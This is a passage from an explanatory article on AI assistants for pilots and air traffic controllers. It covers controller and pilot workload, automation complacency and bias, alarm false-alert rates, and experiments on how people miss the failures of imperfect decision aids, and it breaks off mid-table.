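# AI assistants for pilots and air traffic controllers: human limits, reliance and safety

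## The work of pilots and controllers, and where human attention and memory run out

AI assistants for pilots and air traffic controllers are programs that use artificial intelligence to inform, advise or act alongside the people who fly aircraft and keep them apart. Human-factors researchers call both groups operators because both run a complex system through controls and displays. As early as the 1990s, engineers built CASSY, an experimental cockpit assistant that inferred what the pilot intended and warned when the pilot's actions did not fit the situation. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews CASSY and successors for cockpits and control rooms. Interest in these assistants is now driven by growing air traffic at a time when control centres are short of staff, and by part of the industry wanting to fly airliners with fewer pilots.

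Whether such software helps depends on what operators do all day, and on where they fail without it.

### At the radar screen

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a set distance apart, called separation, while moving them along quickly. In radar-controlled airspace, two aircraft must typically be at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) apart horizontally or at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will lose separation unless someone intervenes.

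No one person could watch a whole country's airspace, so providers divide it into sectors, each a block of air that one or two controllers look after. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed two British operations rooms and interviewed controllers there. They note that controllers must train and qualify on a specific sector before they may work it.

En-route controllers handle flights in the climb, the cruise and the first part of the descent. *The Area Controller*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes their routine as a loop of scanning, planning and executing. Controllers look at each aircraft in turn, usually for a second or two, and try to leave none unattended for more than a minute. When they find a problem, they work out a solution, give the pilots a clearance (permission to fly a particular route or level) and start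 the scan again. Phone calls and radio messages constantly interrupt the scan, which continues until the controller's break, normally after one or two hours.

Most sectors have two controllers. The executive talks to the aircraft, while the planner agrees with neighbouring sectors, mostly by telephone, how each flight will enter and leave. SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller* gives the example of a flight about to enter at 32,000 feet whose pilots want to climb to 40,000. Another aircraft will leave the sector at the same point at 40,000 feet, so the planner sets the first flight's exit level at 38,000. A third aircraft will cross at 36,000, so the planner advises the executive to clear the first flight only to 34,000 for now.

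When the crew call in, the executive controller clears them to 34,000 feet, then notices that they are climbing fast enough to pass above the crossing traffic. The two controllers agree on a new plan. The executive checks that the crew can keep up their rate of climb, then clears them to 38,000 feet. The executive also asks the planner to phone the next sector about a more direct route, which will let the flight reach its requested level sooner. Once the flight is clear of the aircraft at 40,000 feet, it gets its final climb. This one uneventful flight took several clearances, a phone call and two changes of plan.

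The executive controller hands the flight over at the sector boundary by telling the crew to call the next sector. A flight that crosses no other aircraft's path may need only two radio exchanges, one on entering the sector and one on leaving it. Each controller also watches the other's work as far as possible. This is not part of either controller's formal duties, but SKYbrary describes it as a good barrier against errors.

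### In the tower

Tower controllers look after the runways, the taxiways and the air close to the airport, mainly by looking out of the window. According to SKYbrary's *The Tower Controller*, the controller handling a departure approves the engine start and pushback, passes the route clearance, listens while the crew read it back, and corrects any mistakes. The controller then gives a taxi route, an instruction to hold short of the runway or line up on it, and the take-off clearance. Before clearing anyone to take off or land, the controller makes a quick, dedicated scan of the runway. From then until the aircraft is airborne, or has landed and slowed down, the controller stays off the radio unless something is seriously wrong.

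At a small airport one person does all this. Larger airports have a separate ground controller for taxiing aircraft and sometimes a separate position for route clearances. Dividing the work lightens each person's load, but it also means controllers have to pass information to each other. US rules in the FAA's *Chapter 3. Airport Traffic Control*, for instance, require the ground controller to tell the runway controller whenever a departing aircraft has taxied to a runway other than the active one.

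### On the flight deck

An airliner has two pilots, and at any moment one is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. *AC 120-71B* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for airlines, makes the pilot flying responsible for the flight path even when the autopilot has control. The pilot monitoring follows the aircraft's path, speed and systems, keeps up with the controllers' instructions, and calls out anything that departs from the plan. On an approach, the call might be "one dot high", and the pilot flying should answer "correcting" and make the correction. In the FAA's example, if two such calls go unanswered, the pilot monitoring takes control and abandons the landing. According to SKYbrary's *Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*, this cross-check is among the most important reasons for having a second pilot.

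With the autopilot engaged, both pilots spend much of the flight monitoring it. They have to know which mode it is in, what that mode will do next, and whether the aircraft is doing what they asked.

### Where people reach their limits

Two concepts recur in research on this work. Mental workload is how much of a person's mental capacity a task takes up at a given moment. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A controller may see two aircraft clearly and still not foresee that they will meet.

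Working memory, which holds things in mind while a person does something else, has room for about four items, according to a 2001 review by the psychologist Nelson Cowan. Controllers can manage many more aircraft than that because screens, labels and the paper or electronic strips for each flight hold the rest, and because experience lets them treat a stream of traffic as one item. This stops working when something drops out of view. At Los Angeles in February 1991, thirty-five people died after a tower controller told a commuter aircraft to wait on the runway, turned to other traffic, lost track of the commuter aircraft, and cleared a Boeing 737 to land on the same runway.

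People also divide their attention poorly. On the evening of 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided beside Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. One controller was handling both the runway traffic and the helicopters, two positions that the tower could have staffed separately. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026) presents the investigators' findings that the controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" some 10 to 15 minutes before the accident, and that the load eased when one or two helicopters left but rose again about 90 seconds before the collision. According to KSL's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings*, the controller felt overwhelmed when traffic reached 10 aircraft. The controller was switching between aircraft in the air, on the ground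 and passing through.

The tower's conflict alert flagged the two aircraft, but The Washington Times (2026) reported that it had already activated nearly half a dozen times that evening. The system presents every conflict the same way, however severe, and Wilson raised the concern that controllers had become desensitised to it. The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet but did not issue the formal safety alert, so this was more a weak response than a missed alarm. The case cannot establish how much the earlier alerts dulled the reaction to the last one, but it does show that an alarm that usually signals no real danger gives a busy person little help in recognising the exception.

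Watching for rare events is hard even when little else is going on. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they were already detecting fewer of them after the first half-hour. Breaks are one way to address this for controllers, but no rule required one for the supervisor in the Washington tower, who had been at work for more than four hours, including more than two in the supervising position. Wilson inferred from these hours that the supervisor was probably less alert, though nobody measured it. The FAA warns that pilots' monitoring lapses occur in quiet periods as well as busy ones, and that pilots are often unaware of them.

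A sudden demand after a long calm can startle pilots. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic at night, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, which French investigators attributed in part to startle, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. An FAA advisory group lists the flight, along with Colgan Air 3407 and Asiana 214, as a leading example of failed monitoring, so startle was at most one part of what went wrong.

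Several of these limits can combine to cause a loss of situation awareness. In Washington the helicopter crew had reported the airliner in sight and taken responsibility for avoiding it, a practice known as visual separation. This had worked so often that the controller expected it to work again, and because the aircraft converged slowly at night, there were few signs that it was failing. The crew were probably looking at a different aircraft. *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the official finding of the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists the tower team's loss of situation awareness under high workload among the causes. But it puts first the FAA's decision to run a helicopter route close to a runway approach, which better tower software would not have changed, and the FAA's failure to act on warnings about the route.

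### Why workload sets a sector's capacity

A sector usually reaches the limit of what its controller can handle before it runs out of physical space. At a single level, a square of air 50 nautical miles across has room for more than a hundred aircraft spaced 5 miles apart, which is more than any controller could manage.

By SKYbrary's timings, a controller who looked at each aircraft for two seconds every minute and did nothing else could watch 30. If talking, telephoning and planning took half of every minute, the controller could watch 15. The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the traffic, since 10 aircraft make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. Most pairs need only a glance because the aircraft are at different levels or flying apart, so the complexity of the traffic matters as well as the number of aircraft.

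Choosing a solution adds to a controller's workload. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) count roughly 70 headings, in steps of 5 degrees, and 20 levels that a controller might assign to an aircraft in upper airspace. That makes over a thousand combinations for one aircraft, even without considering speed or a second aircraft. Experienced controllers narrow the options by recognising familiar patterns and applying standard remedies.

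The usual response to more traffic is to split the sector. That works for a while, but every flight then crosses more boundaries, and each boundary adds radio calls and coordination. Lasting growth in traffic needs either more controllers or less work per flight. European developers have tried sharing planners between sectors. *A New Multi-Sector Planner Position Improves Task Sharing*, from SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic research, describes a planner who serves up to two executive controllers and can move the sector boundaries to even out their workload.

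### What the tools do now, and what AI would add

Pilots and controllers already use automation for much of their work. An autopilot holds the path that the crew have selected, and collision-avoidance equipment warns pilots of nearby traffic and, at sufficient height, issues instructions to climb or descend. On the ground, conflict-detection tools project flights forward, "what-if" probes let controllers test a clearance before giving it, and monitoring aids flag aircraft that stray from their instructions. Text messages replace some radio calls. Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers could not manage current traffic without such tools but are trained never to rely on one alone. Controllers learn each tool's weaknesses from experience and from colleagues, and check its output against the other tools.

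Conventional automation follows fixed rules for a defined task. According to Causse and colleagues, some of whom helped build the systems they review, an assistant differs because it is meant to assess the situation and the operator's state and adjust its help accordingly.

- **Prediction.** An assistant can forecast where traffic will become complex or when a controller will be overloaded, earlier than an alarm about two particular aircraft could.
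- **Advice.** HARVIS, a cockpit prototype, compares an approach with limits drawn from expert pilots and suggests abandoning the landing when the aircraft exceeds them.
- **Taking over work.** CODA, a prototype for en-route control, estimates the controller's workload from brain and body signals as well as from the traffic. It then chooses between no help, partial delegation and full delegation of tasks, and can handle non-critical flights itself.

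Kent and colleagues describe Agent Mallard, a system that simulates traffic up to an hour ahead, tests each proposed manoeuvre against wind, slow pilot responses and lost radio contact, and issues the clearances. They have tried it only on simplified scenarios.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes these differences using four levels (EASA, 2026), and applies more rules and guidance as the AI's role grows. The examples for Levels 1 to 3 come from EASA's 2024 concept paper. The Level 0 example comes from *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about that paper's successor.

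| Level | Role of the AI | Authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with the operator and no link to a decision | Operator | Software that processes sensor data in the background |
| 1 | Supports the operator's perception, analysis or choice | Operator | Suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2 | Chooses and carries out actions under the operator's oversight | Operator, or partly shared; the operator can override at any time | Decides to continue an automatic landing, which the pilot can still abandon |
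| 3 | Decides and acts with little or no human involvement in real time | AI | Flies a fleet of drones, whose supervisor can end one flight after an alert |

At the lower end of Level 2, the AI performs tasks assigned to it in advance. At the upper end, EASA imagines a virtual co-pilot that talks with the human pilot and renegotiates who does what during the flight, which researchers call human-AI teaming. EASA classifies a system by the most it can do, so CODA would belong at Level 2 even when it leaves everything to the controller, because it can handle flights itself.

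### Relying on a machine that is sometimes wrong

Reliance means acting, or not acting, because of what a machine indicates. It can be explicit, as when a controller accepts a suggested heading, or invisible, as when a controller skips a search because no warning has appeared. Reliance is appropriate when the operator follows the machine when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Psychologists have built formal models of how people decide which to do.

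Operators can fall into automation complacency, checking a machine too little because it has usually worked. In automation bias, a closely related failure, they rely on the machine's output instead of searching for themselves, so they miss what it misses and follow its advice when it is wrong. They can also make the opposite error of ignoring a machine that is right, which loses its benefit.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a controller working alone misses 5 conflicts in 100 and a detection tool misses 2. If the controller keeps searching independently and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same conflict about once in 1,000. If the controller stops searching, the pair will miss 2 in 100. That is still better than the controller alone, so the tool would look successful in an average over ordinary days. But if the tool fails without any sign, a controller who has stopped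 searching may catch nothing.

A trial in which the assistant always works measures only part of its effect. Researchers need to establish whether the operator and assistant together do better than the operator alone, including when the assistant fails.

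## What theory predicts when people rely on an imperfect machine

Long before AI assistants existed, psychologists had reasons to expect that an operator and a machine might do worse together than apart. Most of their arguments concern conventional automation, in chemical plants as well as cockpits. They also apply to AI because they depend mainly on which tasks the machine leaves to the person.

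### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. The operator must now also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires skills that monitoring it does not exercise. Experienced plant operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while novices overshoot and correct. Without practice, operators lose their timing and their feel for how far to move a control, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. The veteran also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

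Taking over from the machine also requires a picture of the current situation. Bainbridge notes that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. An operator who has only been watching and must act within seconds has to decide without that picture, a condition researchers call being "out of the loop".

Bainbridge cites Mackworth's experiments to argue that nobody can watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour. An alarm must therefore detect the faults, which leaves nobody to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge calls the monitoring task "impossible", which overstates the decline in performance that Mackworth found.

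The argument about checking decisions is harder to answer. Designers install a computer because it decides faster than a person or weighs more factors. The person therefore cannot work through its decisions in real time, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. A controller overseeing Agent Mallard, which issues clearances itself, would be in this position.

Bainbridge proposed that the computer make decisions by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. Researchers now use the term conformance for how closely a machine's solution matches the operator's own. Bainbridge also wanted automation to fail obviously, because an automatic system that keeps correcting for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late.

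Automation can still improve performance, and it should help most when workload is high. Bainbridge cites one study in which people controlled a single variable better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, computer help made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer's decisions. Bainbridge also argues that the most reliable automation may need the most operator training, because it gives people the least practice.

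*Ironies of Automation* treats people mainly as having skills that decay. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that designers treat variation in how people work as a liability, although procedures and automation work only because people adapt them to circumstances. If that is right, counting human errors understates what a machine would have to replace, because the count omits the times when someone adapted and nothing went wrong.

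### Stages and levels of automation

How much trouble an imperfect machine is likely to cause depends on which part of the job it takes over. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For a conflict between two aircraft, the stages might be tracking them by radar, projecting their paths, picking a new heading and sending the clearance.

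At each stage the machine can do more or less of the work. The three researchers used a ten-point scale that Sheridan had helped to devise in the 1970s. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10 the computer acts alone and ignores the person.

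For air traffic control, they advised that designers could heavily automate the first two stages if the automation was reliable. They set a lower limit for choosing an action. Unless the risk was low, the computer should suggest an action but not carry it out. A controller who has good information but no advice still has to think about the traffic, whereas one who is given a finished decision starts thinking only after noticing that something is wrong.

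The FAA's human-factors design standard includes such a scale, a table of levels from high to low, in its chapter *Automation* (2003). Kaliardos, of the FAA, argues in *Enough Fluff* (2022) that levels of automation mislead people who use them to make decisions.

In Kaliardos's example, driving a car involves three functions, which are controlling speed, steering and responding to objects. Each has a normal and a fallback mode, may or may not include judging the surroundings, and divides into decisions and actions. That makes 24 combinations before assigning each to the driver or the car, but the motor industry's standard has six levels of automation. An aircraft may have hundreds of functions, and the FAA's specialists examine them in detail before approving a design. Some airlines tried to base their operating policies on levels of automation, and many had to revise them to match what crews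 did.

The objection is strongest when someone gives a whole aircraft a single level. It is weaker against the four-stage model, which rates each stage separately, and Kaliardos accepts that categories help in research and description. EASA's levels fall between these two cases because they classify individual AI systems, but only by the most each system can do. Two systems at Level 2 may therefore leave their operators with quite different work. A level can indicate roughly how much scrutiny a system needs, but a designer cannot use it to determine what the operator will have to notice, or how quickly.

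### Trust and reliance

Operators rarely understand a complex machine fully, so they use trust to decide when to depend on it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, a person can have one without the other. A pilot may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, and an overloaded controller may depend on a tool they distrust.

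Lee and See describe three ways in which trust can fit or fail to fit a machine's abilities:

- Calibration is whether the amount of trust matches what the machine can do. Too much leads to misuse, and too little to disuse.
- Resolution is how far trust changes when the machine's capability changes. It is poor if a large drop in capability barely affects trust.
- Specificity is whether trust follows particular functions and moments, or only the system's general record.

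Suppose a conflict detector is right 99% of the time for level aircraft and 80% of the time for climbing ones. A controller who places the same moderate trust in it in both cases may be well calibrated on average, but will check level aircraft too much and climbing ones too little.

People base trust on what the machine has done (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it for (purpose). Trust based on only one of these is more fragile. With many machine-learning systems, operators cannot see the process, so they have to rely more on past performance, which contains little information about rare failures.

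Asking operators how much they trust a system is a poor test of whether they use it well. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will score 95% without ever telling right advice from wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, but 20 of them used novices, which limits what they can show about professionals. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots relied on automation more than students did.

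### Alarms, silence and rare events

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) separates two kinds of trust in an alarm. Compliance is responding when the alarm sounds, and reliance is relaxing when it does not. False alarms should weaken compliance, an effect known as crying wolf, and misses should weaken reliance. Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, to cover both behaviours.

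Real conflicts are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. Let b be the share of cases that are real conflicts, s the share of those that the tool detects, and f the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. The probability that an alert is real is then:

P(conflict | alert) = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose a hypothetical tool has s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, and one case in a thousand is a conflict. Among 100,000 cases, 100 are conflicts, and the tool detects 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless cases, or 4,995. Only 95 of its 5,090 alerts, about 2%, are real. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) made the same argument about collision warnings in cars.

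The tool's designers could reduce false alerts by raising its alert threshold, but it would then miss more conflicts. Signal detection theory can be used to estimate this trade-off. It assumes that the tool gives every case a danger score, and that the scores for harmless and dangerous cases form two overlapping bell curves. The table's figures assume that both curves have the same spread and that only the threshold changes.

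| False-alarm rate f | Conflicts detected, of 100 | Conflicts missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 83 | 17 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 42 | 100 | 37% |

Only a better detector avoids this trade-off. To make half the alerts real while still detecting 95 conflicts, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, roughly one-fiftieth of the starting rate. This is harder further ahead in time, because the aircraft's future positions are less certain. An AI assistant meant to warn earlier than today's tools must therefore predict considerably better to keep the same rate of false alerts.

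Designers usually set alert thresholds low because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe predict that operators will then respond more slowly to alerts, but will also feel safer when the system is silent and give more attention to other work. The extra alerts interrupt that work, so the net effect on it is hard to predict.

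Their laboratory alert shows how much an experiment can differ from operations. At its neutral setting, 46 of the 80 cases were conflicts, and the system gave 46 alerts, of which 36 were real. With the same detection and false-alarm rates but only one conflict per thousand cases, fewer than 3 in 1,000 alerts would be real. People may respond quite differently to an alert that is usually right than to one that is almost always false.

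The formula also leaves out differences between cases that controllers take into account. For example, a controller who has already noticed two aircraft on crossing paths has good reason to take an alert about them seriously. Designers can help by grading alerts by severity, although Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from three levels over two. The Washington tower's system did not grade its alerts this way.

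### What slips past both

Safety depends most on how many conflicts both the machine and the person miss. If the machine misses a share m of conflicts and the person catches a share c of those misses, the pair misses m(1 − c). Suppose the machine misses 2% of conflicts and an unaided person misses 1%. The pair misses fewer than the person alone only if 0.02 × (1 − c) is below 0.01, so the person must catch more than half of what the machine misses.

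This is a demanding standard. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly difficult goals for human oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and synergy, where the human and AI together perform better than either alone. In the example, a controller who caught a third of the machine's misses would be detecting some errors, but the pair would still do worse than an unaided controller.

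If the person searched as hard as they would without the machine, and their misses were unrelated to the machine's, c would be 99%. But poor radar data or an unexpected turn may cause both to miss the same thing.

The example also assumes that the person acts on every correct alert. Let d be the share they wrongly dismiss, which adds (1 − m)d to the total. If d is 1%, the person must catch more than 99% of the machine's misses for the pair to do better than the machine alone. False alarms that lead people to dismiss correct alerts can therefore cancel the benefit of a good detector, even when the operator remains vigilant.

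The value of c is also unlikely to stay fixed when the machine improves. Suppose a machine misses 2% of cases and operators catch 80% of those misses, so the pair misses 0.4%. Engineers then cut the machine's misses to 0.5%, but operators now see few failures and catch only 10% of them. The pair now misses 0.45%, slightly more than before, although the machine misses only a quarter as many. These figures are invented to show that the reversal is possible. Whether it happens depends on how quickly checking declines as the machine improves, which only experiments can establish.

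The calculation counts all misses equally and leaves out the time operators spend on false alerts. It also assumes that catching a problem late is as good as catching it early, which is rarely true when two aircraft are closing on each other.

### Tool or teammate

Some researchers think designers can keep c high by making the machine behave more like a colleague. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work together and to signal when one can no longer do so. A team player must also be predictable, accept direction, make its status and intentions obvious, and help direct its partners' attention without making coordination take too much effort.

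Executive and planner controllers already do much of this when they revise a climb together and watch each other's work. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) attributes such predictability between people to common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that partners share. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) reduces the requirements for machines to two. Users must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily.

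Kaliardos objects that much of the language of teaming describes nothing an engineer can test. The FAA does not accept "situation awareness" alone as the purpose of a cockpit display. It approves traffic displays for specific uses, such as helping pilots find another aircraft through the window or prepare for a manoeuvre. "Mutual trust" would be even harder to evaluate. Kaliardos also shows that four recommendations from the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), such as that people must be able to predict the AI system's behaviour, read equally well with "automation" in place of "AI". But Kaliardos accepts that machine learning brings its own difficulty, which is explaining how the system reached an output.

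The two sides disagree more about vocabulary than about design. Klein and colleagues demand visible intentions, which a designer could turn into a rule that a regulator could test. For example, the assistant must show each clearance 30 seconds before sending it, and the controller must be able to cancel it with one action. "Shared understanding" is harder to turn into a testable rule.

Another problem with the word "teammate" is that it might increase trust without any change in what the machine can do, since Lee and See describe evidence that people respond socially to computers. *What's in a Name?* (2026) finds that use of the term has spread faster than the evidence for it, and examines how calling an AI a teammate, a support or a tool affects people's acceptance of it.

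Unlike software, a human colleague can be held responsible for a mistake. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* describes Pritchett's concern that aviation rules leave a gap between authority and responsibility. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" when overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Calling software a teammate is therefore misleading about who shares the responsibility, though the idea of teaming is a useful source of design requirements if someone translates them into functions that can be tested.

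### Predictions that evidence can check

These theories predict the direction of effects much better than their size. Each prediction below could turn out to be wrong.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Operators catch a smaller share of a machine's misses as it becomes more reliable | Catch rates that hold steady as reliability rises |
| Frequent false alerts slow or weaken responses to real ones | Equally fast and accurate responses whatever the false-alert rate |
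| A wrong recommendation does more harm than a failure to supply information | Similar losses from both kinds of failure |
| Operators who have been watching take over less well than those who have been in control, and unpractised skills decline | No difference after long periods of automated work |
| Operators judge advice better when it resembles their own solutions or they can see the reasons for it | Greater acceptance of right and wrong advice alike |
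| Assistance helps most when workload is high, and checking it can cost more than it saves when workload is low | The same benefit at every level of workload |

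## Experiments on missed failures and wrong advice

To test such predictions, psychologists give people an aid that fails at planned moments and count how many failures each person catches. In the better experiments, they also compare these people's performance with that of people doing the same task without the aid. Most of the aids described here contain no AI. The experimenters scripted the right and wrong answers in advance, so they knew exactly how reliable each aid was.

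### Failures that the aid does not report

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simple simulation on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to notice any malfunction the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

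After about 20 minutes, people using the routine with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its misses than people using the one whose reliability changed. Changing reliability probably gives people a reason to keep checking. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the misses very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They therefore overlooked misses in the first experiment because other tasks competed for their attention. This is also evidence against Bainbridge's view that monitoring is impossible, at least for half an hour.

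*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews later research on where people direct their attention when using automation. In one experiment, people caught more of an aid's failures when it was less reliable, as the theory predicts. But even with a poor aid, they caught fewer than people who monitored by hand. Eye-tracking studies found that participants who missed failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated task. Two teams then moved that display to the centre of the screen, but this did not solve the problem.

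Some researchers object to calling this behaviour complacency. A person who seldom checks a very reliable system, and spends the time on tasks that must be done by hand, may be dividing their attention sensibly, even though they will occasionally miss a failure. On this view, experimenters should compare how often people check with how often they ought to, rather than infer carelessness from a miss. The objection matters for controllers because checking the machine more often leaves them less time for other aircraft.

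### Advice that is wrong

Psychologists divide automation bias into omission errors (missing a problem that the aid fails to flag) and commission errors (following the aid's wrong advice). Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues measured both. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each.

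The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Out of 100 events, the aid was right on 88, missed 6 and gave a wrong instruction on 6. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

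| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The columns for the unaided students show how they handled the same events without instructions from the aid. Their score of 6.0 is the total minus the other rows. The aided students did better overall, with about 11 more correct responses where the aid was right and about 6 fewer where it failed. If each error on the 12 failures had counted twice as much as an ordinary error, the aid would have done more harm than good.

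Students with the aid caught 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it caught 97% of them. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% instead of 59%, but the reported average of 2.44 misses out of 6 works out to 59%.) Only one student with the aid followed none of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They also did not use it to free attention for other tasks, since they steered no better than the unaided group and found the work just as hard. The students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people leave the monitoring to an aid without first deciding that it is reliable enough.

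Professional pilots make the same errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had pilots of aircraft with modern electronic displays fly simulated scenarios in which they could miss a failure or follow wrong advice. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that when pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire, virtually all of them shut the engine down, although they had been reminded of five other signs of fire they could check.

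The pilots' decision to act on a single warning may have been reasonable, because pilots practise a fast response to engine fires and ignoring a real fire may be far worse than shutting down a healthy engine. But checking the other indications first would have taken little time, and a habit of acting on a single warning would be dangerous with an assistant that gives many kinds of advice, most of it less urgent than a fire.

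### Controllers with an imperfect conflict detector

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested how well experienced, fully qualified controllers detected conflicts between aircraft in simulated traffic, with and without an automated detection aid. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

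The aid therefore made experienced controllers worse at the task it was meant to support, when they most needed to do it themselves. However, the finding concerns a single conflict, so it gives little indication of how large the loss would be across different kinds of traffic.

The setting also differed from today's control rooms. Metzger and Parasuraman simulated "free flight", a proposal under which pilots would choose their own heading, height and speed and take the main responsibility for staying clear of other aircraft. Controllers who do not issue clearances have less reason to know where each aircraft is going. The loss might therefore be smaller for controllers who still direct traffic, but it might be just as large for those supervising an AI system that issues clearances, because they too would be monitoring decisions they had not made.

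The level of automation also seems to matter. Arathi Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic control simulator with four levels of automation, according to General Aviation News (2009). When the automation failed, people who had worked with more of it were less able to detect impending collisions. This agrees with the advice of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens to be more cautious about automating decisions than about automating information, though it does not show how much automation is too much.

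### Is a poor aid worse than none?

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon concluded that an aid which is right less than about 70% of the time is more likely to lower performance than to raise it. Researchers still quote this figure, though others give the threshold as 70 to 75%.

*Separation Management*, a technical note for the FAA (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), explains how Wickens and Dixon reached this number. They collected 16 studies containing 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. They scored each comparison +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise. A few scored +2 or −2 because a study had tested several levels of reliability. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aids' reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95%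 confidence interval from 63 to 77%.

This scoring ignores the size of each effect, so a tiny benefit in a large study can score +1 while a large benefit in a small study can score 0. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using Cohen's d, which measures effect size as the difference between the two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much individual results vary. A positive d means people did better with the aid. Values around 0.2 are small and those around 0.8 are large.

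They also dropped several of the original studies, mostly because these lacked a usable comparison with unaided people, and added three others. That left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. With R as the share of cases the aid gets right, the new line was:

d = 7.11R − 4.64

The fitted line crosses zero at 65% reliability, but this is weak confirmation because the estimate is imprecise. When Rein and colleagues repeatedly resampled the data, the 95% interval for the crossing point ran from 39 to 72%. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the effects. All the negative effects came from two studies by the same research group with similar tasks, and without them there would be no crossing point to estimate.

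Aids of similar reliability had very different effects, as some of the comparisons in their analysis show:

| Participants and task | Aid's reliability | Aid's errors | Effect of the aid (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified controllers, air traffic control | 67% | Misses | 0.07 |
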